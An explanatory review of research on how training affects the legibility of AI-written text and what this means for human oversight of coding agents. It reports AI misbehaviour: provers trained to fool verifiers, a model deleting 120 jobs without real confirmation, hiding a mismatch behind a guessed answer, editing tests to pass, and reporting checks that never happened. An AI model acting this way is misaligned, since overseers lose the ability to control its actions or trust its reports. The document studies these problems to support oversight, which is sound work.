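Training without a length penalty can make text long and hard to understand. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and applying only a small penalty for drifting from the original model. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct.

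This is bad for clarity, and it also complicates the theory about compression, because a reward that ignores clarity may produce rambling as easily as shorthand. Shorthand develops only if something pushes the model to use fewer words. Clark and colleagues hypothesize that the limit on how much text a model can take in at once creates such pressure, but they tested only an explicit length penalty.

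### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to keep the accuracy without losing checkability. They adapted an idea that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021, in which one model, the prover, has to convince another, the verifier. There are three parts to play:

- The verifier is a small model that scores how likely a solution is to be right. In the main experiment its initial training had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.
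- The helpful prover is a large model whose instructions are to solve the problem and explain every step.
- The sneaky prover is the same large model with an extra instruction to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

The researchers split the problems in half so that the verifier and the prover never trained on the same ones. Training then went in rounds:

1. The starting prover writes many solutions to each problem, some of them wrong through ordinary mistakes.
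2. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover trains in both roles. Its reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the answer suits the role, which means right for the helpful prover and wrong for the sneaky one.
4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's right ones.
5. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, both models return to their starting state, and the next round begins.

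Only the data carries over between rounds. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round tends to fail in the next, because the new verifier was trained on examples of it.

For each group of solutions to the same problem, the researchers subtracted the group's average verifier score from each solution's score. Solutions that were not above average received a reward of −1. An above-average solution received its score as the reward if its answer suited the role, and the negative of that score if it didn't. Here is an invented group of four solutions.

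| Answer | Score relative to the average | Reward as helpful prover | Reward as sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The third row creates the pressure for clarity, because the helpful prover gets no reward for a correct answer unless the small verifier recognizes it as correct.

Training worked less well with a stricter reward, which gave a prover credit for convincing the verifier only when its answer suited its role. The researchers think the two provers soon developed distinct styles under this reward, so the verifier could sort solutions by style rather than by their mathematics. Under the reward in the table, a small classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

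The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. Both round 3 multiplications are correct, but the mistake is in translating the problem into numbers, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss it.

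The size of the verifier mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller still, training became unstable and the prover wrote badly. With one as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues say better settings might have improved the results in either case. A weak reader seems useful for training a clear writer, as long as the reader can follow the subject at all.

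### Human checkers and the legibility tax

The researchers tested whether text that a small model could check was also easier for people to check. They recruited 75 people and gave them 45 seconds per solution. The checkers judged whether the whole solution was valid, without paper or a calculator, and were never told whether they were right. Each saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model, so accepting everything would have scored 50%. The team dropped four checkers who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments.

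Checkers became slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as its training went on. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. But they became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they did as well on these as on the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

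The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). This 20-point loss in accuracy is the legibility tax. OpenAI says that the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness, which implies that the starting model solved roughly 40%.

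The test with people is the strongest evidence in this area because it measures what readers can do and separates right from wrong solutions fairly. Its main weakness is that the team left out any problem for which a model's solutions were all right or all wrong. As a model improves, it solves the easy problems every time, so solutions to the remaining problems may be harder to check regardless of style. This could explain some of the decline under correctness-only training, but it is unlikely to explain why solutions became unintelligible.

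An earlier pilot with ten checkers gave less reliable results. People caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, and there was no significant benefit for them when the prover's reward was just the verifier's score, with no helpful or sneaky role. But the checkers saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected both findings, and Kirchner and colleagues flag the pilot as potentially flawed.

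The method also needs problems with known answers. The team tested it on one set of easy problems, using models that are now more than two years old. Someone checking a long bug fix has more than 45 seconds but no answer key, and there may be no single right answer.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated how much accuracy a model loses when trained to write clearly, because their model used the same text to reason and to explain. A model works out its answer as it writes, so training it to write clearly may also limit how well it reasons. They suggested letting one model reason without this constraint and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. This would also avoid training the reasoning itself for clarity, which they feared could teach a model to hide its intentions.

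Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver, based on the seven-billion-parameter model Llama 2, only to give correct answers, then kept it fixed. They used a second copy of the model as the translator, which reads the problem and the solver's rough work and writes a clear solution. The game then runs as before, with a sneaky translator that tries to get a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to accept wrong answers. The helpful translator must keep the solver's answer, whether or not it is correct.

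| System | School mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The 22.3% figure is less reliable. It comes from the researchers' own version of the 2024 game, with much smaller models, a different training algorithm and other changes. They stopped it in round 4 of a planned eight. The ordinary prover also had to write its proof without reasoning first, whereas the translator could build on the solver's work. Kim and Lee say this lack of prior reasoning might have been another main cause of the tax.

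No people checked the translations. Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and they print one example. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before training, the translator gave all the steps, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it gave yesterday's 42, today's 126 and "Answer: 168", without showing the addition.

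The sneaky translator's final version has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The two texts are nearly identical except for the last number, and the honest one lacks the line that would show a reader why 168 is right. Presumably the verifier had learned to do the addition itself. A person can also do it in this case, but a translator that leaves out whatever its verifier can fill in will leave out more as verifiers improve.

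The translation may also depart from the solution while keeping its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if the two final answers match. This is much weaker than the usual meaning, in which faithful text reflects what the model actually computed. They instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. If the solver had guessed, the translator could make up a plausible derivation without lowering its reward.

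Wrong answers make this worse. The solver fails on 43% of the test problems, and the translator still has to argue for the solver's answer. The researchers note in their proof that both translators are then trying to trick the verifier. They tried to discourage this by making the reward negative for a convincing translation of a wrong answer. But a below-average translation got a fixed −2, and with only four translations in each group, the normalised score can't go much above 1.7, so even the most convincing argument for a wrong answer earned more than an unconvincing one.

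### Rewarding readable wording directly

Developers can instead add a term to the reward that scores the wording itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this to reduce one specific fault, the mixing of languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company first trained a model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its reasoning grew longer, but the text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

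For the next model, R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words.

Reasoning text of 200 words with ten in the wrong language would score 0.95. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward. It reports that the change slightly reduced performance but suited human preferences and made the text more readable.

The reward doesn't fully explain R1's better prose. DeepSeek also began R1's training with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that human annotators had corrected some of them. The score also detects only language mixing, so an unclear sentence such as "The guard is gated on the stale flag" would score 1 because it is entirely in English.

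Later work also found a trade-off between accuracy and answering in the user's language. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a small model to reason in many languages, then removed the language-consistency reward to measure its effect. Accuracy went up, but the model answered every question in English, so the improvement would be useless to someone who reads no English.

R1's final answers had a different reward from its reasoning. For general requests, a reward model scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning. The reward model was trained on preferences from another model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared pairs of answers, rather than on preferences from human readers. DeepSeek used this reward only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps R1 could learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. A clarity score from a model judge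 would probably need a similar limit.

Readability formulas have had little success as rewards. *ALaRM* (2024) chose a grammar checker over a readability formula and a score for using the right language, because the grammar checker did better when the researchers compared pairs of outputs.

### Rewarding evenly spread information

Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, start from the theory that people include optional words to spread information fairly evenly, so that no single word carries too much. An optional "that", for example, signals an unexpected clause just before it begins. A length penalty discourages these words, so a reward for spreading information evenly might bring them back.

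Their measure of roughness uses each word's surprisal and that of its neighbours. For three words in a row, it takes

|first + third − 2 × second|

and averages this over the text. It is zero when surprisal rises or falls steadily and large when one word sticks out. The surprisal values invented earlier for "The retry path swallows it" were 2, 10, 3, 9 and 2 bits, which give a roughness of 13.7. For "The program never reports the error" they were 2, 6, 5, 5, 1 and 2, which give 3.75. (The real method works on tokens and natural logarithms, but the comparison comes out the same way.)

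The full score is

score = α × spread − (1 − α) × roughness,

where spread is the standard deviation of surprisal over the whole text and α is 0.25 in the best version. Despite the theory's name, the score therefore favours *more* variation over the text as a whole, as long as the changes are gradual. Li and Xu defend this by pointing out that long texts naturally move between light and dense passages. When they rewarded evenness at both scales, Llama 3 got worse, and another model, Mistral, nearly doubled the length of its answers.

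Training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model until the preferred answers score higher. The researchers used a reward model to choose the preferred answers and other models to judge the results. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, they compared their method with SimPO, an established method that scores an answer by how predictable its words are on average.

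| Test | Before training | SimPO | Li and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | 26.0% | 51.9% | 49.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 45.8% | 60.8% | 63.2% |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 40.8% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 7.2 out of 10 | 7.3 | 7.5 |

The percentages are win rates against GPT-4's answers, corrected for length on AlpacaEval. The new method scores higher in two comparisons and lower in two, and Li and Xu put the error on AlpacaEval at about 2.5 points. These tests measure overall answer quality, so a small gain in clarity would barely change the scores.

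In a second test, the researchers examined the use of "that" in over 4,800 sentences from recorded telephone conversations. They counted "that" as necessary wherever including it made the surprisal smoother, and checked whether each model gave "that" a higher probability than the next word of the clause. Their method was right 1,021 times, compared with 960 for SimPO and 843 for the baseline without preference training.

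Most of the new method's lead over SimPO disappears once the number of cases is taken into account. Each model's own probabilities determined where "that" counted as necessary, so the three models faced different tests. The new method had 867 such cases and was right on 78% of them, while SimPO had 798 and was right on 77%. Where "that" was redundant, all three models still preferred to include it about 91% of the time. The test therefore offers little evidence that rewarding smoothness taught the model when to leave "that" out, or that the model chose better than SimPO when to include it.

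A deeper problem is that the surprisal comes from the model being trained. We imagined earlier that a model trained on coding sessions would give "retry" 5 bits and "swallows" 2. With those values, the opaque sentence's roughness drops to 2.3, below the plain one's 3.75, so a reward for smoothness would favour the jargon. Taking surprisal from a small model trained on ordinary prose might avoid this, and such models also predict people's reading times better.

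### Proven and conjectured causes of opaque style

Experiments support two causes of unclear writing. A length penalty makes a small model drop optional words, and the effect spreads to similar constructions. Training for correct answers alone can make solutions so hard to follow that people check them less accurately, at least in school mathematics. Only the second result involved human readers. There is weaker evidence that a model's style drifts randomly when the reward ignores wording and nothing holds the style in place. This evidence comes from the few runs with no length penalty and no penalty for changing style.

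Clark and colleagues combine these findings to explain how commercial assistants write. They propose that training on code and mathematics, under pressure to save tokens, produces a dense dialect that suits models better than readers, though they call parts of this explanation speculation. The Olmo models are consistent with it, since the reasoning version writes less like people than the base version, but the two versions differ in more than one stage of training. The idea that long conversations cause compression is also untested. No experiment here has made a model start using undefined terms or leaving out facts its reader needs, the faults that do the most to make an agent's report hard to understand.

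A more direct test would be to train one mid-sized model to fix bugs, with and without a length penalty on its final report, and then ask programmers who read the reports what each fix did. Another run should penalise only the length of the reasoning. If reports became hard to understand in that run too, exempting them from the penalty wouldn't be enough to keep them clear.

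## Deployed assistants and human oversight

People who supervise coding agents read the agents' plans, permission requests and reports on finished work. In 2026, users complained that these texts had become hard to follow and nicknamed the style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude.

### "Claudish" and its translator

In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the university, describes a style that packs technical terms such as "gated on" and "load-bearing" into very short statements about complicated relationships. When he looked more closely, he found that many of the terms already existed in technical fields he didn't know well. He suggests that Claude can draw exact terms from many fields, as no one person could. A sentence written this way may be precise even if hardly any readers know all its terms.

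Deng built a translator to make the style easier to see, and it has had over a million views on X. *Compile by Training*, the paper on the method behind it, describes one program for each direction of translation, each built from a written specification. Under the specification for translating Claudish into English, the output must be worded directly, keep the same meaning, and avoid structural metaphors and redundant contrasts.

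### Complaints from users

*Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) traces how complaints about Claude Code moved from one habit to the next. In July 2025 a user complained about flattery, reporting that the agent had answered the instruction "Yes please" with "You're absolutely right!" On 26 April 2026 someone filed a bug report about how often Opus 4.7 wrote "load-bearing". One user counted 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Opus 4.6 and 12.0 in Opus 4.7.

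Jadhav calls this a thin basis for a 24-fold increase, but is certain there was an increase because the complaints are so consistent. The count is arguably better evidence than the complaints, because people notice a word more once others have joked about it, so complaints can increase without any change in the model. However, the count comes from one person's sessions, which may have involved different work with each model.

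In a Reddit post of 6 July 2026, a user described a problem closer to opaque style, complaining of "dense sentences and made-up compound words" and of undefined concepts in specifications and plans. The post drew more than 700 upvotes and 376 comments, according to mcp.directory's guide *Stop Claude from inventing jargon*. One programmer replied that Claude wrote "clique" for "group" and had begun shortening "initialVerification", a term from their application, to "IV". Another user had understood so little of Claude's writing that they first suspected they had brain fog. The guide points out that undefined terms do more damage in a plan than in a chat, because colleagues who never saw the conversation read the plan later.

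*'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (The AI Downside, August 2026), an article on an anonymous site that collects complaints about AI, quoted Reddit posts from one week. One user kept asking Claude to rewrite its summaries in simpler language. Another had to look up words in Claude's answers, which they had never had to do with other models. Gemini and ChatGPT users also complained, but partly about padding, grammatical errors and invented numbers.

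Complaints about style cover several different faults. Future of Being Human's *Why I'm falling out of love with Claude* criticizes Opus 4.7 for endless clichés, which are tiresome but usually easy to understand. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) objects to short, punchy sentences and finds Anthropic's public writing easier to read.

Other people like the way Claude writes. *What is everyone talking about this week*, Hosie's spring 2026 column in *Country Life*, calls Claude "a mercifully plain speaker". This doesn't contradict the programmers, because Hosie is a lifestyle columnist and presumably reads few reports on bug fixes.

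A vocal minority of programmers in the July thread also defended the terse style, pointing out that "footgun" (a feature that makes it easy to harm your own program) and "idempotent" (giving the same result however many times it runs) are standard terms much older than Claude. For readers who know them, a paraphrase takes longer to read and may be less exact. mcp.directory suggests keeping a term only if its reader can be expected to know it, which would keep "footgun" but replace "clique" with "group". When the site's staff told Claude only to "write simply", it started defining "API" for software developers, who all know the term.

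### What complaints can show

Complaints show that some readers have trouble understanding AI-written text, and what kind of trouble they have. Details such as "IV" are especially useful because a researcher can count similar cases or write a question about them. The complaints also show that the problem affects plans and specifications, which people keep.

Complaints can't show how common the problem is. Nobody knows how many people read the July thread and had no such trouble, and some people may have upvoted the post only because they found it funny. The AI Downside searched specifically for complaints, and extended its search from two days to a week after finding too little.

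Complaints also don't reveal the readers most at risk, who don't realize they have misunderstood. For example, an assistant might write "The retry path swallows it", meaning that the retry code hides an error. A product manager who takes this to mean that trying again fixes the error could approve the release and would have no reason to complain.

A developer could estimate how often users misunderstand what the agent did by choosing sessions at random and asking those users to describe it. Counting requests for a simpler version would take less work, but it would miss people like the product manager, who didn't ask for one.

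### Developers' statements and measurements

At a developer town hall in January 2026, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read", TechRadar reports. Altman answered, "I think we just screwed that up". According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he said that OpenAI had put coding and reasoning first and that later versions of GPT-5 should write better than GPT-4.5.

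This is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint because Altman had reason to defend the product. His explanation, which concerns the company's priorities, fits the idea that training for correct answers can harm clarity, but it doesn't identify what in the training changed the prose.

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's testing, with each release. In its summary of safety findings, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more "illegible thinking" than in Opus 4.8 but less unfaithful thinking. The summary gives no figure for either change. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of another model, Mythos 5, as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader is less able to detect misbehaviour from it.

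In a separate review of Opus 5's training, Anthropic's staff found none of the drift into dense notation that they had seen in Mythos 5. They had Opus 4.8 summarise about one and a half million training episodes, but summaries are a poor place to look for odd wording because the model puts the content into its own words. Claude models read only about 400 of the transcripts in full.

These findings concern reasoning text, not the messages a model writes to its users. Anthropic also collected comments from people who tried Opus 5 before its release. The themes it lists include over-dramatic phrasing, a condescending tone and occasional switches into another language, but not undefined terms or compressed sentences. However, Anthropic was tracking comments about the model's alignment and character, so complaints about clarity may have gone elsewhere.

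Anthropic's automated audit comes closer to measuring what users learn. In about 3,200 test sessions per model, one model probes the model under study, and a judge model, Mythos 5, scores the results. One score is for leaving out important information, and Opus 5 did much better on it than recent models. A judge with access to the whole session can detect omissions that the user cannot. But the score doesn't measure whether a person would have understood what the model did include.

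### The argument for oversight

Unclear writing matters for safety if three things are true:

1. People approve actions, review code and investigate incidents partly from what the assistant writes.
2. When they misunderstand it, some errors get through.
3. Assistants produce text and code faster than people can read them.

In one session of Anthropic's audit, Opus 5 received a reminder to get the user's confirmation before deleting any data. The model treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient confirmation and deleted 120 jobs. If it had asked, the wording of its question would have mattered, because a user would learn much less from "Proceed with the batch cleanup?" than from "Delete all 120 jobs?"

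The assistant's own account matters more when people stop reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also examines Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The paper points out that a person can do all this without understanding the work.

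The second claim has the weakest support, because its evidence comes from other kinds of text. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, people checking mathematics became less accurate as the solutions became harder to follow. In Wen and colleagues' study, students approved more wrong programs after training had made the model's code more tangled. Nobody has yet run such an experiment on current agents' reports. A confused reader may also refuse approval or ask for an explanation, in which case opaque wording wastes time but no error gets through. Readers are less likely to do this when short of time, which is why the third claim matters.

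### Review load at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the shared code. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

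The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
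| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50 | about 150 |
| No review by a person | 11 | about 99 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The study supports the claim about volume, but it doesn't show how many changes people approved without understanding them, because a silent approval may follow careful reading. It also didn't measure how clearly the agents described their changes.

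The share of the company's pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient, and that neither figure captures hidden defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

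Reverting (undoing) a change also requires someone to notice the fault and trace it to that change. If people understand the code less well, they may revert less often even as faults accumulate. The share of reverts can also fall simply because the number of pull requests grew. Developers made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, but 1.8 times as many pull requests.

The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new code repositories, so it may not be typical. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found little review in open-source projects, where maintainers closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicitly reviewing them. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

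A simple calculation shows how clarity and volume interact:

faults caught = share of reports read × share of faults noticed in those reports.

Clear reports help oversight only if they don't make readers much less critical. Suppose a reviewer has an hour for 30 reports and notices half the faults in any report they read. If opaque wording makes each report take three minutes, they read 20 and catch a third of all the faults. If plain wording cuts this to two minutes, they read all 30 and catch half. But if the plain wording is also more persuasive, so that they notice only 30% of the faults in each report, they catch 30% overall, slightly less than with the opaque reports.

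### Checking actions and tests

Reviewers could ignore an agent's prose and check what it did. One of Anthropic's own examples supports this. Opus 5 was answering a multiple-choice accounting question and calculated 5,700 − 2,400 = 3,300, which wasn't among the options. It guessed another option, about $3,600, and presented it as the result of the subtraction. It left the 2,400 total out of its answer because including it would have exposed the mismatch. The answer was readable, but only someone who redid the calculation from the original figures would have caught the error. Anthropic found answers this misleading, or worse, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

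Limits on what an agent can do don't depend on the agent's wording either. A system that blocked deletions until the user clicked a button would have saved the 120 jobs, whatever the model had written about having permission.

Tests are a less complete answer, because they cover only what someone thought to test. The invented program could pass a test that it keeps running after the check fails, without its users ever learning of the error. Agents can also interfere with tests. Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training found cases of the model editing or deleting tests to pass.

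Someone therefore still has to know what the program should do, which failures the tests would detect, and whether the agent changed the tests. In a long session, the record of the agent's actions is too long to read, so reviewers will want a summary, which has to be clear.

### Translators and monitors

A second model could rewrite the first one's reports or watch for problems, as is already common practice. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", as saying that staff have little choice but to have one copy of Astra read another's output. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 summarise one and a half million training episodes, more than any team of people could have read.

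A translator that sees only the report can improve its wording but can't supply a missing fact, so it would be much more useful if it also saw the code and the session record. It could still introduce mistakes, and a reader who sees only the translation wouldn't know. Even the trained translators in the experiments on clarity sometimes dropped the step that showed why an answer was right.

Adding models also gives unverified claims more chances to spread. A review of Opus 5's safety assessment, which Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to write, cited early evidence that Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents working under it without checking them. A manager who reads the final report may not know which claims have been checked.

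People still have to decide what counts as a problem, compare a sample of the monitor's verdicts with the original work, and decide what to do about the cases it flags. In Anthropic's training review, models found the noteworthy episodes and a person then examined the claims about them. The reviewer needs a clear description from the monitor. If the monitor's evidence is reasoning text, the reviewer also needs to remember that readers often misjudge which steps a model relied on.

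### Learning the style

Deng sees practical benefits in learning Claudish, because a reader who knows it can understand a compressed report without asking for a simpler one. He has already caught himself calling things "byte-identical". Learning it is reasonable for a team that works with one agent every day.

Learning a model's writing style helps less with terms that the model invents for a single project. Nobody could have learned in advance that "IV" stood for "initialVerification". The style also changes with each new model. Jadhav describes how complaints moved from one phrase to another as Anthropic released new versions, and Clark and colleagues found fewer difficult constructions in Opus 5.5 than in Opus 5.

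Many people who need the reports will never spend hours with the agent. They include managers who approve releases, new colleagues, and investigators called in after something has gone wrong. An investigator may have to read months of reports by several models, perhaps with no one left on the team who remembers what the terms in them meant.

Knowing the vocabulary doesn't help readers notice omissions, and may make omissions harder to notice. Someone who easily reads "gated on the stale flag" may feel that they understand the fault, and not ask whether the program's users would ever learn of it. To notice what is missing, even fluent readers need to know what a complete report on the job would contain.

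### A test for deployers

An organisation that uses an agent can find out whether its own staff understand the agent's reports. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar check for AI laboratories, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who have to answer without help from AI. If they can't explain it, work that depends on it stops until they can. Their audit tests whether people understand the work, however they came to know about it. A test of the reports has to show what readers learn from the text, and could run as follows:

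1. Draw about 20 reports at random from finished jobs, so that nobody acts on the test versions. Add some from risky jobs if the random sample contains few.
2. Have an engineer write the questions and answers from the changed code and the session record, without using the report.
3. Prepare a second version of each report that has the same facts in plainer wording. A person should check that it adds and removes nothing.
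4. In half of the reports, plant the same error in both versions.
5. Recruit the people who normally read such reports, and assign them one version of each at random. Programmers and managers should get separate results.
6. Give readers their usual time and their usual access to code and logs, but no AI assistant. Ask them to answer the questions and to accept or reject the report.

The questions should cover what the agent did and what remains uncertain. For the invented report, suppose the session record shows that the agent read the code but did not run or change it.

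| Question | Answer from the record | Does the plain version say so? |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when the check fails? | The program tries again and never reports the error | Yes |
| Did the agent repair the fault? | No | No |
| Did it see the fault happen? | No, it inferred the fault from the code | No |
| What should someone do next? | Run the program with out-of-date data and see what it reports | No |

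The plain version is much easier to understand than the opaque one, but it answers only one of the four questions. A manager who reads it could still believe that the agent had fixed the fault. To prevent this, the agent has to include what it did and what its claims are based on, as well as rewording the report.

The planted errors should resemble mistakes that agents actually make. Anthropic describes several in its review of Opus 5's training, including reporting checks that never took place, inventing program output and declaring a job finished despite a visible defect. A test version might say "All 14 tests passed" when the record contains no test run. Another might leave out a failed test, which readers will probably find harder to catch.

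If 20 readers each judge 20 reports, the test produces 400 judgments, including 100 in each style on reports with a planted error. If the judgments were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the styles would be up to about 14 percentage points. The test could detect a fall in missed errors from 60% to 40%, but not from 50% to 45%. Readers will probably also do better in the test than in everyday practice, because they know that someone will mark their answers. Bodkin and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people check more when they feel accountable.

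If readers of the plain version answer more questions correctly and catch more planted errors, the organisation should have the agent write that way. If they answer more questions correctly but also accept more false reports, clearer wording isn't enough, and each important claim should link to the test result or line of code that supports it. If programmers do well and managers don't, the two groups need different reports. An agent's style can change with a new model, so the organisation should repeat the test before switching models.
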